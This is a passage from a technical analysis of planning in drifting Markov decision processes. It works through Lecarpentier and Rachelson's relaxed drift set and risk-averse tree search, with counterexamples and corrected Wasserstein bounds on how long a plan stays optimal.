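In the relaxed set, the model at depth $k$ can be $kL_p$ from the snapshot in one direction, and the model at depth $k+1$ can be $(k+1)L_p$ from it in the opposite direction. Neighbouring models can then differ by up to $(2k+1)L_p$, although the real environment can move only $L_p$ between them. At $k=5$, the adversary can make a change eleven times as large as the real environment can.

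Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of a wind that blows hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. They study an adversary who disturbs the agent's observations or actions within a fixed range, but a wide enough relaxed drift set allows the same reversal. They warn that protecting an agent against such reversals can make its policy too conservative.

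A small trading problem shows how much this can cost. A trader plans to buy a share one step from now and sell it one step later. Let $\theta_k$ be the price $k$ steps ahead minus the price now, so $\theta_0=0$, and suppose the price moves by at most 0.1 a step. The trader loses $\theta_1-\theta_2$. The price can fall by at most 0.1 between the purchase and the sale, so the true worst loss is 0.1. In the relaxed set, the price can be 0.1 above today's at the purchase and 0.2 below it at the sale, for a loss of 0.3. If the trader can pay 0.2 to cancel the deal, a planner that uses the relaxed set will pay it, even though the deal can lose at most 0.1.

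The gap grows with each reversal. A trader who buys and sells five times in ten steps can lose at most 0.5, but the relaxed worst case puts every purchase at the top of the cone and every sale at the bottom, for a loss of 0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 5.5.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether any guarantee relates the relaxed problem to the original one. Lecarpentier and Rachelson replied that no generic bound on the gap was known. They had introduced the relaxation only to make a bottom-up search possible, and thought further work should look for algorithms that do without it. In the trading problem, the relaxed loss over $n$ steps is $n+1$ times the true worst loss, so no fixed ratio can hold for all problems with a shared parameter of this kind. The reviewer also asked for a comparison of the relaxed answer with a brute-force solution on a small map, which would have measured the gap in one case,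 but the published paper doesn't include this comparison.

The two sets give the same worst case when the harmful direction never reverses. If the trader already owns ten shares and sells one at each of the next ten steps, a lower price hurts every time, so the worst sequence in the relaxed set is $\theta_k=-0.1k$. This sequence moves by exactly 0.1 a step, so it also obeys the step-by-step limit. Both sets give a worst loss of 5.5, and this time the loss could really happen. The sets also agree on the survival figure of 0.31, because a higher chance of falling is worse at every step. For transition models generally, the sets agree whenever the worst models at successive depths lie along one straight line from the snapshot, since the environment can drift steadily along it.

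The relaxation is also exact for any plan that cannot use the same action in the same state at different steps. The bound that Lecarpentier and Rachelson use applies to each state and action separately, so it links an action in a given state only to the same action in that state at other steps. A robot that walks straight across the bridge can be on each plank at only one step. The adversary can therefore move the model for each plank in equal steps towards the worst one for that step without breaking the step-by-step limit. The relaxed value can be too low only for other plans, in which the agent may wait, return, or reach the same state by routes of different lengths.

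The step-by-step set would not help the trader either. Buying and selling are different actions, so separate limits on each would still allow a loss of 0.3. To get the true figure of 0.1, the trader has to place the limit on the price itself.

### When the bound says nothing

The ball of allowed transition distributions grows with each step until it contains every distribution. Two distributions on a map can be at most $D$ apart, where $D$ is the largest distance between two states, so the transition bound excludes nothing after $k$ steps if $kL_p\ge D$. Rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the reward bound excludes nothing from step $2/L_r$ onward. For example, a fall probability that can change by up to 0.02 a step may take any value after 50 steps.

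How much this matters depends partly on the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, steps from 50 onwards carry about 0.5% of the total weight, so the planner loses little if the bound doesn't restrict what happens at those steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same steps carry about 60%.

The bound can become useless for choosing between actions much earlier, as soon as the ball reaches the nearest disaster. If the water is at distance $d$ from the cell where the robot means to land, the adversary can put the robot in the water with certainty once $kL_p\ge d$. In their bridge test, Lecarpentier and Rachelson set $L_p=1$, which lets the adversary move all of an outcome's probability by one cell one step ahead. On the simplified bridge, this is enough to put the robot in the water on its second move, so the worst-case value of going right is −0.9. The railings on the left bridge do not change the Wasserstein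 ball. If the same bound applies there and water lies beside that bridge too, going left is also worth −0.9, and the planner has no reason to prefer either route.

A planner who knows about the railings can set $L_p$ to zero for moves on the left bridge. The containment proof handles each state and action separately, so it still holds with different bounds for different moves.

A NeurIPS reviewer raised the same concern, noting that the constant has to be quite small for the set to exclude anything, because the limit grows with every time step. The reviewer asked how plausible such a small constant was, and how the assumption compared with a limit on the size of the change. In their reply, Lecarpentier and Rachelson distinguished an environment that can move arbitrarily far, but slowly, from one that cannot move far from the current snapshot. They considered both realistic and suggested combining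 them by capping the distance from the snapshot at a constant $C$. They did not discuss how small $L_p$ is in practice, and the planner still needs a value for it from physical knowledge or past data.

With the cap, the ball at depth $k$ has radius $\min(kL_p,\,C)$. If the chance of a fall can rise by 0.02 a step but never above 0.1, the cap raises the worst-case survival probability from 0.31 to 0.43 over ten steps and from 0.007 to 0.15 over twenty. But if the environment stays within $C$ of some base model, the cap around the snapshot should be $2C$, because the snapshot and a later model may lie at opposite edges of that region.

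Liang and colleagues also combine two limits, one on the size of each disturbance, $\varepsilon$, and one on the change from one step to the next. Two disturbances of size $\varepsilon$ can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a limit on change above $2\varepsilon$ has no effect. In their experiments they set this limit to about $\varepsilon/5$, so a disturbance at full strength in one direction needs about ten steps to reach full strength in the other.

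## How far drift can move the value of a plan

A drift bound limits changes in the model, but a planner compares actions by their values. To find out how much drift could cost, or how soon a different plan could become better, the planner has to turn the limit on the model into a limit on values. Lecarpentier and Rachelson offer two results for this purpose. Property 1 is the limit already mentioned on the drift of expected reward, $L_R=L_r+L_p$ per step. Property 6 is about a fixed policy $\pi$. Let $U_t(s)$ be the value of $\pi$ in the snapshot at step $t$, as if that snapshot lasted forever. Then

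$$|U_t(s)-U_{t_0}(s)|\;\le\;\frac{L_R}{1-\gamma}\,|t-t_0| .$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing a small loss over all future steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, losing 0.1 at every step adds up to a discounted loss of 1. RATS relies on Property 6 when it estimates values at the leaves of its search tree.

Neither property holds in general. Both proofs need rewards or values to change gradually from one state to the next, and the definition of a drift-bounded MDP does not require this.

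### The missing assumption

The proof of Property 1 splits the change in expected reward between steps $t_0$ and $t$ into two sums:

$$R_t-R_{t_0}=\sum_{s'} r_t(s,a,s')\,\big[p_t(s')-p_{t_0}(s')\big]+\sum_{s'} p_{t_0}(s')\,\big[r_t(s,a,s')-r_{t_0}(s,a,s')\big].$$

The second sum is at most $L_r|t-t_0|$ by definition. The bound on $W_1$ limits the first sum to $L_p|t-t_0|$ only if the reward is a 1-Lipschitz function of the next state. Bounded rewards need not meet this condition, as in the example of the neighbouring goal and hole.

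The proof of Property 6 works by induction on the number of steps $n$ that the value counts. It has to bound the term

$$A=\sum_{s'}\big[r_{t_0}(s,a,s')+\gamma\,U^{(n-1)}_{t_0}(s')\big]\,\big[p_{t_0}(s')-p_t(s')\big].$$

The proof's argument does not justify the bound $A\le L_p|t-t_0|$. It relies on the first bracket never exceeding $1/(1-\gamma)$ and on the constant function $1/(1-\gamma)$ being 1-Lipschitz. But a function that stays below a constant can be arbitrarily steep, so this upper bound does not make the bracket 1-Lipschitz. The constant cannot replace the bracket either, because $p_{t_0}-p_t$ is positive for some states and negative for others. If it could, $A$ would never be positive, however far the transitions had drifted, because a constant has the same expectation under every distribution.

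Adding $L_r$ and $L_p$ also mixes units. $L_r$ is reward per step and $L_p$ is distance per step, so their sum depends on whether the map is in metres or centimetres. A correct bound needs a factor that converts distance into value.

### A counterexample with two states

In this example, a good state and a bad state are at distance 1. The reward is +1 for each step that starts in the good state and −1 for each step that starts in the bad state. The agent has no choices and stays where it is. With $\gamma=0.9$, the good state has value 10 and the bad state has value −10.

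Now let the good state leak: from the next step on, each move from it ends in the bad state with probability 0.1. This shifts a tenth of the probability by one unit, so $L_p=0.1$. The rewards do not change, so $L_r=0$. The new value $v$ of the good state satisfies

$$v=1+0.9\,\big[0.9\,v+0.1\times(-10)\big],$$

which gives $v=0.1/0.19\approx0.53$. The value has fallen by 9.47, although Property 6 allows a fall of only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

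Property 1 still holds in this version because the expected reward in each state stays the same. It fails if the reward depends on which state the agent lands in. If landing in the good state gives +1 and landing in the bad one gives −1, the leak lowers the expected reward in the good state from 1 to 0.8, a drift of twice the stated limit of 0.1.

Property 6 would still fail if rewards changed more gradually between states. If the two states are 2 units apart, the rewards in the first version change by exactly 1 per unit of distance. The leak then counts as a drift of 0.2 and the stated bound rises to 2, but the value still falls by 9.47. An agent that slips into the bad state stays there, so a reward difference of 2 per step adds up to a value difference of 20.

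### A bound that includes the steepness of values

To fix this, let $K$ be the steepness of the values in the first snapshot, so that $U_0(s')$ and $U_0(s'')$ differ by at most $K$ times the distance between $s'$ and $s''$. Let $D_R$ be the most that the expected reward can change in one step. If rewards for different next states differ by at most $M$ per unit of distance between those states, $D_R$ is at most $L_r+ML_p$.

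Subtracting the Bellman equations of two neighbouring snapshots, with the action that $\pi$ takes in state $s$, gives

$$U_0(s)-U_1(s)=\big[R_0-R_1\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p_0(s')-p_1(s')\big]U_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_1(s')\big[U_0(s')-U_1(s')\big].$$

The first term is at most $D_R$ in size. The bound on $W_1$ limits the second to $\gamma K L_p$. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between $U_0$ and $U_1$ in any state, the third term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. So $\Delta\le D_R+\gamma K L_p+\gamma\Delta$, and therefore

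$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{D_R+\gamma K L_p}{1-\gamma}.$$

Over $k$ steps the bound is $k$ times as large. The same $K$ applies for every $k$ because we can compare the first snapshot directly with the one $k$ steps later. A planner with the current model can therefore compute $K$ without knowing how steep future values will be.

In the two-state example, the first snapshot has values of 10 and −10 at distance 1, so its steepness is $K=20$ and the bound allows a fall of 0.9 × 20 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 18. The argument also works with the steepness of the second snapshot, 10.53, which gives a bound of 9.47. The value falls by exactly this amount, so no formula in these quantities can give a smaller bound here and still be valid for every MDP.

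When rewards do not depend on the next state, $D_R=L_r$, and the original bound, Property 6, holds if $\gamma K\le1$. A planner can meet this condition by measuring distance in a smaller unit, as long as it restates $L_p$ in that unit. If the two states are 20 units apart instead of 1, $K$ drops to 1 and $L_p$ rises to 2. Property 6 then limits the fall in value to 20, which is correct but not very informative.

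### Bounds that ignore distance

Boundedness is enough if the drift bound limits the amount of probability that moves, however far it moves. Zouitine and colleagues use this kind of limit in Theorem 6.2 of their paper. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a reward drift of at most $L_r$ per step, and a transition drift of at most $L_P$ in the $L_1$ norm, $\sum_{s'}|p_t(s')-p_{t+1}(s')|$, which is twice the total variation distance. The worst-case return of a fixed policy, with each model again treated as permanent, then changes per step by at most

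$$L'=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,L_r .$$

The proof tracks the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state. A transition drift of $L_P$ can change these shares by at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Converting the shares into return introduces the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

When nothing is known about steepness, the corrected bound also contains the squared factor, because rewards between 0 and 1 allow values anywhere between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and neighbouring states may have values at opposite ends of that range. With $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem multiplies transition drift by 90, while Property 6 multiplies it by 10. In *Tracking Drift*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive a bound of the same form while studying how random an agent's actions should be as its environment drifts. Under an objective that also rewards randomness, the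 best action values change by at most $(\Delta_r+\gamma V_{\max}\Delta_P)/(1-\gamma)$ per step. Here $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_P$ are the changes in rewards and transitions, the latter in the $L_1$ norm, and $V_{\max}$, the largest possible value, replaces $K$.

The corrected Wasserstein bound is much tighter than the $L_1$ bound where nearby states have similar values. Suppose a gust carries a glider exactly one metre further than before, with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1. All of the probability has moved, so the $L_1$ change is 2 and Theorem 6.2 allows the value to change by 180, even though values can't differ by more than 10. If values vary by at most 0.01 per metre, the corrected Wasserstein bound is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 / 0.1 = 0.09.

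### When values are not too steep

On a finite map $K$ is always finite, though it can be very large when a goal lies next to a hole. In a continuous space it can be infinite. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, give a sufficient condition for a finite $K$. Suppose that rewards change by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance between starting states, and that two starting states at distance $d$ lead, under the same action, to outcome distributions at most $\kappa d$ apart in $W_1$. If $\gamma\kappa<1$, the optimal values satisfy

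$$K\le\frac{\ell}{1-\gamma\kappa}.$$

The two starting states earn rewards that differ by at most $\ell d$ now, $\gamma\kappa\,\ell d$ one step later, $(\gamma\kappa)^2\ell d$ after that, and so on. The series converges only if discounting shrinks the differences faster than the dynamics spread them. With $\gamma=0.9$, this condition allows nearby states to move apart by up to 11% per step. In the two-state example, $\ell=2$ and $\kappa=1$, so the formula gives $K\le20$, and this bound is exact.

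This condition covers optimal values, including the value of a policy that is optimal in the current snapshot. The values of other policies can change more sharply between states. For example, if a policy heads for the goal on one side of a line and for the hole on the other, its value may drop suddenly at the line, even if both rewards and dynamics are smooth.

Smooth rewards and dynamics do not guarantee smooth optimal values either. Wang and Blanchet (2026) show this in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* with a process that has a single action. The state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step until it reaches 1. In one case of their example, $\gamma=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ and the reward is 0 up to $x=\tfrac12$ and $\sqrt x-\gamma$ above it. The value is then $\sqrt x$. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 raises the value by 0.01, a hundred times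 the distance, and this ratio grows without limit for smaller and smaller moves from 0. Here $\kappa=2$, so $\gamma\kappa\approx1.41$ and the sufficient condition fails.

Wang and Blanchet also prove that planning against a Wasserstein adversary removes this problem. If the adversary may choose any outcome distribution within $W_1$ distance $\delta>0$ of the nominal one, the robust value is Lipschitz whenever the rewards and nominal dynamics are Lipschitz and, in unbounded spaces, do not grow too fast. The Lipschitz constant of the robust value is of order $1/\delta$.

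The argument starts from two nearby states whose nominal distributions lie a small distance $\rho$ apart. The ball of radius $\delta$ around one distribution fits inside the ball of radius $\delta+\rho$ around the other, so it is enough to bound how far the extra $\rho$ lets the adversary lower the value. Assume non-negative rewards, and let $H$ be the expected value without an adversary. As the radius grows from 0, the worst-case value starts at $H$, falls ever more slowly, and never drops below 0. At radius $\delta$ it therefore falls at a rate of at most $H/\delta$, and the extra $\rho$ lowers it by at most $H\rho/\delta$. In the square-root example with $\delta=0.1$, this limits the steepness to about 21. A ball in Kullback–Leibler divergence does not limit the steepness in this example, because the doubling process is deterministic. Such a ball contains only the nominal outcome, so the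 value is still $\sqrt x$.

When the drift is slow, however, a finite $K$ of this kind can still be large. In the relaxed drift set, the adversary's ball has radius $kL_p$ at depth $k$, so the steepness there can be of order $1/(kL_p)$. The bound on values multiplies this steepness by $L_p$, and the product need not shrink as the drift slows down.

### How long a snapshot plan stays optimal

The corrected bound also applies to optimal action values, because taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge a difference between two snapshots. Let $c$ be the most that any optimal action value can move per step:

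$$c=\frac{D_R+\gamma K L_p}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is now the steepness of the optimal values in the current snapshot. Let $g$ be the action gap, the lead of the best action over the second best. After $k$ steps the best action may have lost $ck$ and its rival may have gained $ck$, so the lead is at least $g-2ck$. The best action in the original snapshot therefore stays best in each new snapshot for

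$$k<\frac{g}{2c}\ \text{steps}.$$

Suppose an agent must choose between two loops with rewards of 0.55 and 0.50 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, their values are 5.5 and 5.0, so the gap is $g=0.5$. The transitions do not drift, and rewards can change by at most $L_r=0.001$ per step, so $c=0.01$ and the first loop stays ahead for 25 steps. This limit is tight, because if the first reward falls by 0.001 per step and the second rises by 0.001, both equal 0.525 at step 25.

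This lifetime applies to the plan that a snapshot planner would choose. The best choice in the drifting environment can change sooner, because rewards keep changing after the agent has committed to a loop. At step 16, the first loop still gives a reward of 0.534 and the second 0.516, but the two already have equal value over the rest of the run. In general, allowing for future drift shortens the guaranteed lifetime by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps. That is nine steps here, and in this case a snapshot planner would switch exactly that late.

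Transition drift can make plans go out of date much faster, and here the gap in Property 6 matters. Suppose the agent in the good state of the two-state example has a second action, which leads to a safe loop worth 9.5. Staying is worth 10, so $g=0.5$ again. The leak into the bad state starts at 0 and grows by 0.001 per step, so $L_p=0.001$. Property 6 would give $c=0.01$ and a lifetime of 25 steps. With $K=20$, the corrected bound gives $c=0.18$ and a guaranteed lifetime of 1.4 steps. The value of staying actually falls to 9.82, 9.65 and 9.47 over the first three steps, so the plan is out of date at the third, when staying is worth less than 9.5.

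The lifetime is even shorter on the icing bridge. If the robot is still on the island at step 1, the snapshot value of the right bridge has dropped from 0.81 to 0.344, well below the left bridge's 0.656.

When the gap in value between two routes is small, the old plan may stop being optimal at once, but the agent loses little by keeping it for the first few steps. In a snapshot $k$ steps later, the old policy is worth at least its original value minus $ck$, and the new optimum is at most the original value plus $ck$. Keeping the old policy therefore loses at most $2ck$ compared with the best policy for the new snapshot.

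### Stability certificates for a drifting MDP

Zhang and colleagues develop a continuous version of this calculation. They treat the changing environment as a smooth path of MDPs and compute how fast the optimal action values move along it. Adding up this speed $v_u$ between two points on the path limits the total movement:

$$\|Q^*_{\tau}-Q^*_{\tau_0}\|_\infty\le\int_{\tau_0}^{\tau}v_u\,du .$$

Here $Q^*_\tau$ stands for the optimal action values at point $\tau$, and the left-hand side is the largest change in any of them. If the integral is at most $\varepsilon$, the gap has shrunk by at most $2\varepsilon$. The best actions stay the same throughout what the paper calls a gap-safe region, the set of points where the movement stays within $\varepsilon$ and the gap stays above a chosen margin. At constant speed $c$, this gives the lifetime of $g/(2c)$.

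The integral gives a tighter bound when the drift speed varies. Suppose each action value can move by up to 0.04 per step for five steps and then stops. Each value moves by at most 0.2 in total, so the gap between two actions shrinks by at most 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 never disappears. Assuming a speed of 0.04 throughout would guarantee the plan for only six steps. Planning with the tighter bound requires knowing in advance when the drift will slow down.

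The paper's printed limit on how fast values can change multiplies transition drift by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, although it already includes the steepness of the value function. When drift is measured in ordinary $W_1$, the paper's formula for the derivative needs only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which agrees with the corrected bound. At $\gamma=0.9$, the printed factor is ten times larger than necessary, so when only the transitions drift, it gives a plan a tenth of the lifetime that the corrected bound does.

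Their main theorem adds two terms, one for changes in the speed of drift and one for "kinks", the points where two actions tie and the best policy switches. The bound on optimal values derived above needs neither term. The best policy can change abruptly at a tie, but the optimal value cannot jump because both actions are worth the same there.

Ties between actions are a bigger problem for the lifetime. Zhang and colleagues define the action gap as the smallest lead of the best action over the next best in any state, so if one remote corner of a map has two equally short ways out, the gap is zero for the whole map. They suggest counting only states that matter, such as those the agent visits along the path. A planner can limit the action gap to those states, but its bound on value changes must still cover every state the agent might reach.

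They checked the theory on rings of states with a reward peak that gradually moved around the ring. The rings were small enough to solve exactly, and the bound exceeded the true change in the optimal values by what they describe as a modest constant factor. They also built a scheduler that estimates drift and action gaps from recent experience and adjusts how fast a learning agent updates. On a lunar-landing task with drifting gravity and added noise, it raised the final score of DQN, a standard deep-learning method, from 105 to 263. This result supports adapting to estimated drift, but it does not test the certificates, which require the true drift speed and action gap.

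## Risk-averse tree search: planning against the worst drift

RATS plans with the relaxed set by treating the future as a game. The agent picks actions, the adversary picks models, and a search tree works out what each should do. Lecarpentier and Rachelson based it on minimax search, the classical method for two-player games such as chess, except that their adversary picks probabilities instead of moves. At every time step the planner goes through the same routine:

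1. Take the current snapshot and make the present state the root of a tree.
2. Grow the full tree to a fixed depth $d_{\max}$, with a branch for every action and for every state that might come next.
3. Give every leaf a value, using a rough estimate called a heuristic if the run has not ended there.
4. Pass the values back up, taking the minimum over the relaxed set at chance nodes and the maximum over actions at decision nodes.
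5. Take the best action at the root, obtain a new snapshot, throw the tree away and start again.

The relaxed set has radius zero for the current move, so a tree one move deep has no adversary, and any caution must come from the leaf values.

### A tree two moves deep

At step 0, the robot is on the first plank of the right bridge and every plank is dry. Moves on the right bridge can drift by $L_p=0.2$ cells per step, while moves on the railed left bridge do not drift. Rewards are fixed. Each successor's value includes the reward for landing there, so the goal counts as 1 and water as −1. Leaf values come from the snapshot, and $\gamma=0.9$.

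| Depth | State and action | Radius | Worst outcome | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second plank, walk on | 0.2 | Goal 0.9, water 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Second plank, turn back | 0.2 | First plank 0.8, water 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | Island, go left | 0 | Left bridge | 0.656 |
| 1 | Island, go right | 0.2 | First plank 0.8, water 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0 | First plank, walk on | 0 | Second plank | 0.72 |
| 0 | First plank, turn back | 0 | Island | 0.59 |

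The nearest water to the goal is two cells away, so a budget of 0.2 cells lets the adversary cause a fall on the last move with probability 0.1. The water beside the first plank is one cell away from it, so the same budget allows a probability of 0.2 there. At depth 1, the robot's best choices are to walk on from the second plank (value 0.80) and to go left from the island (value 0.656). Discounting these values once gives the two values at the root, and the robot walks on.

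A snapshot planner would also walk on, but it would value that choice at 0.9. The two planners choose different actions once $L_p$ exceeds about 0.34. With $L_p=0.6$, for example, the adversary can set the chance of a fall on the last move to 0.3. The risk-averse planner then values walking on at 0.36 and has the robot turn back.

Suppose the robot has walked on with $L_p=0.2$, and the next snapshot shows a 0.1 chance of slipping. The last move is now at the root of a new tree, so the planner values it at 0.8 with no further allowance for drift.

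### Where the adversary sends the probability

The minimum at a chance node looks like a search over infinitely many distributions. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's Property 3 replaces it with a formula. The worst expected reward is the snapshot's reward minus $kL_R$. For transitions, let $C=kL_p$ be the budget at depth $k$, let $s^*$ be the successor with the lowest value, and let $\delta_{s^*}$ be the distribution that puts everything on $s^*$. The formula is

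$$\hat p=(1-\alpha)\,p_0+\alpha\,\delta_{s^*},\qquad \alpha=\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{C}{W_1(\delta_{s^*},p_0)}\Big).$$

It moves the same share $\alpha$ of each outcome's probability to the worst successor, stopping when the budget runs out.

This formula does not always give the true minimum. Suppose three states lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3 and have values 0, −0.9 and −1. In the snapshot the agent lands at position 0 for certain, and the budget is 1. The worst state is 3 units away, so $\alpha=1/3$ and the formula gives −0.33. But the budget lets the adversary move all the probability to position 1, which gives −0.9. If the worst state were at position 100, the formula would give −0.01, and the true minimum would still be −0.9.

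An adversary with a transport budget compares moves by their damage per unit of distance, which is 0.9 for moving to position 1 and only 0.33 for moving to position 3. For a snapshot with a single certain outcome, the exact worst-case value can be read from a plot of each state's value against its distance from that outcome. Here the points are (0, 0), (1, −0.9) and (3, −1). The worst-case value is the height at distance $C$ of their lower convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath them, as long as $C$ does not exceed the distance to the worst state. Property 3 instead uses a straight line from the first point to the last. At $C=2$, the envelope is at −0.95, with half the probability at position 1 and half at position 3, while the line is at −0.67.

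The formula can also take probability from the wrong states. Suppose the snapshot puts half the probability at distance 1 from a bad state and half at distance 9. The bad state is worth −1, the others are worth 0, and the budget is 0.5. Property 3 moves a tenth of each half to the bad state, for a value of −0.1. Moving only the nearer half uses the whole budget and gives −0.5. *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019) solves a problem of this form, where as much probability as possible must be put on one point. This is a knapsack problem, and the solution is to move probability from the nearest outcomes first.

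A further difficulty is that $s^*$ is not unique on a grid with many holes, because the holes all have the same value. In the depth-two tree, the water beside the second plank is two cells from the goal, and the water beside the first plank is three. The formula gives 0.80 for the last move if $s^*$ is the nearer water and 0.87 if it is the farther.

The proof of Property 3 treats the problem as gradient descent, but it does not justify its conclusion that the direction of descent under the Wasserstein limit is straight towards $\delta_{s^*}$. It shows correctly that $\delta_{s^*}$ would be the best choice without the limit, and that moving straight towards it never produces an invalid distribution. But many other directions also keep the distribution valid, including the one towards position 1, and the proof never compares how much damage they do for the same budget.

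The formula is exact when there are only two possible next states, because probability can only move from one to the other. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, derive the same result for a good state and a catastrophe at distance $D$, where a budget of $\varepsilon$ raises the probability of catastrophe by $\varepsilon/D$. They note that with three or more states, the worst case moves probability to the nearest low-value states.

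### The exact minimum in one variable

The exact minimum is not much harder to compute. Let $v(s'')$ be the value of landing in $s''$. Then

$$\min_{W_1(p,p_0)\le C}\sum_{s''}p(s'')\,v(s'')=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\sum_{s'}p_0(s')\,\min_{s''}\big[v(s'')+\lambda\,d(s',s'')\big]-\lambda C\Big\}.$$

Ganguly and Křetínský give this version for finite state spaces. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form inside the robust Bellman recursion.

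The variable $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For a given $\lambda$, the adversary moves the probability on each outcome $s'$ separately to the position where the value plus the distance penalty is lowest. The term $-\lambda C$ subtracts the penalty for using the full budget. In the three-state example at $\lambda=0.5$, this sum is 0 for staying at position 0, −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4 for moving to position 1, and −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 for moving to position 3. The lowest is −0.4, and subtracting $\lambda C = 0.5$ gives a total of −0.9. Every $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.9 gives this same total, and no $\lambda$ gives a higher one.

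One half of the equality has a short proof. Take any transport plan $J$ that stays within the budget, where $J(s',s'')$ is the probability moved from $s'$ to $s''$. Then

$$\sum_{s',s''}J\,v(s'')=\sum_{s',s''}J\,\big[v(s'')+\lambda\,d(s',s'')\big]-\lambda\sum_{s',s''}J\,d(s',s'').$$

The first sum on the right is at least the average of the lowest costs, and the last term subtracts at most $\lambda C$, so every $\lambda \ge 0$ gives a valid lower bound on the minimum. A planner that stops searching for the best $\lambda$ too early may therefore underestimate the minimum and be a little too cautious, but it can't overestimate the minimum. Linear programming duality guarantees that some $\lambda$ gives the minimum exactly.

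$\lambda$ is easy to find because the expression in braces is concave in $\lambda$, and Ganguly and Křetínský show that some best $\lambda$ is at most the steepness of $v$. Above that, no move of probability lowers the value by more than the penalty $\lambda$ puts on it. A planner can therefore search by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and the steepness. Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020) prove in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* that if the snapshot has $N$ possible outcomes, some worst case has at most $N+1$. The adversary can achieve this by splitting the probability of at most one outcome between two destinations, as in the even split between positions 1 and 3 at a budget of 2.

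Several papers make such backups faster. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (2018) gives an exact method for balls in the $L_1$ norm, with a running time almost linear in the number of states. For Wasserstein sets, early work used general convex programming. Grand-Clément and Kroer replaced this with a faster iterative scheme in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* (2020). In *Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs*, Yu, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out that this scheme performs poorly when the discount factor is close to one or the user needs high accuracy. They instead use two nested interval-halving searches, one over a dual variable like $\lambda$. The resulting running time is linear in the number of actions and almost linear in the number of states.

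RATS cannot use the algorithm of Yu and colleagues unchanged, because their Wasserstein ball is a set of distributions over whole transition models. The distance between two of these models depends on their probabilities, not on how far apart the next states are. RATS can still use their method of searching over a Lagrange multiplier.

### Too cautious and too hopeful

The distribution in Property 3 is always inside the allowed ball, because it lies on the straight line from $p_0$ to $\delta_{s^*}$, no farther than the ball's edge. The adversary could therefore choose it, so the true minimum is never higher than the formula's value. Passing values up the tree preserves this inequality, so at every node, a tree that uses the formula gives a value at least as high as a tree that uses the exact minimum with the same leaves.

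The relaxed set causes an error in the opposite direction, as it did in the trading problem, and the two errors need not cancel. The value RATS computes can be below the step-by-step worst case in one state and above it in another, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound on what the agent will earn.

The optimistic error can change the agent's choice. Suppose the root offers two actions, one leading to a state whose only move is the one in the three-state example above, with $L_p=1$, and the other to a safe state worth −0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the formula values the first action at 0.9 × (−0.33) = −0.30 and the second at −0.45, so the agent takes the first. One step of permitted drift can then send the agent to position 1 for certain, which makes the first action worth −0.81. This future can occur because the relaxed and step-by-step sets are identical one step ahead.

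Lecarpentier and Rachelson write that a deep enough tree gives the optimal risk-averse policy, the one that maximises the worst-case value for any evolution of the environment. This would be true of the relaxed set if every chance node used the exact minimum, but with Property 3 it is true of neither set, and a deeper tree does not help. In the example, the formula is off by 0.57 one move below the root, or 0.51 after discounting, however deep the search goes.

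The reward half of Property 3 also needs a change, because $L_R=L_r+L_p$ depends on an assumption that often fails on grids. A planner can avoid $L_R$ by counting the reward for landing in $s''$ as part of $v(s'')$, as in the depth-two tree, and subtracting only $kL_r$ for drift in the rewards themselves. The dual formula then accounts for how changing transitions affect expected reward.

### What the full tree costs

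Property 4 puts the cost of running RATS for $B$ time steps at

$$O\big(B\,|S|^{1.5}\,|A|\,(|S||A|)^{d_{\max}}\big),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The last factor is the number of leaves, about 100 million in the earlier example with ten states, four actions and a depth of five. The other factors bring the total to about 13 billion operations per decision, ignoring constants, or 1.3 trillion for a run of 100 steps. Each extra level of depth multiplies the cost by 40.

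The tree is this wide because a Wasserstein adversary can move a little probability to any state, so RATS gives each chance node a branch for each of the ten states. A snapshot tree of depth five on a dry grid has only 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves, since every action there has one certain result.

The factor $|S|^{1.5}$ comes from counting $|S|^{2.5}$ operations at each chance node, the worst case for computing a Wasserstein distance by linear programming. Property 3 only uses the distance to a distribution concentrated on one state. There is only one way to move all the probability to that state, so the distance is the average $\sum_{s'}p_0(s')\,d(s',s^*)$, which takes about $|S|$ operations and removes the factor $|S|^{1.5}$. The factor $|A|$ is also unnecessary, because it represents choosing the best action at the root, which happens once per tree rather than once per node. Removing both factors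 reduces the operations per decision from 13 billion to about 100 million. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's conference poster gives a much larger figure, $O(|S|^{3.5}|A|^2)^{d_{\max}}$, which raises the work done at a node to the power of the depth even though the search evaluates each node once.

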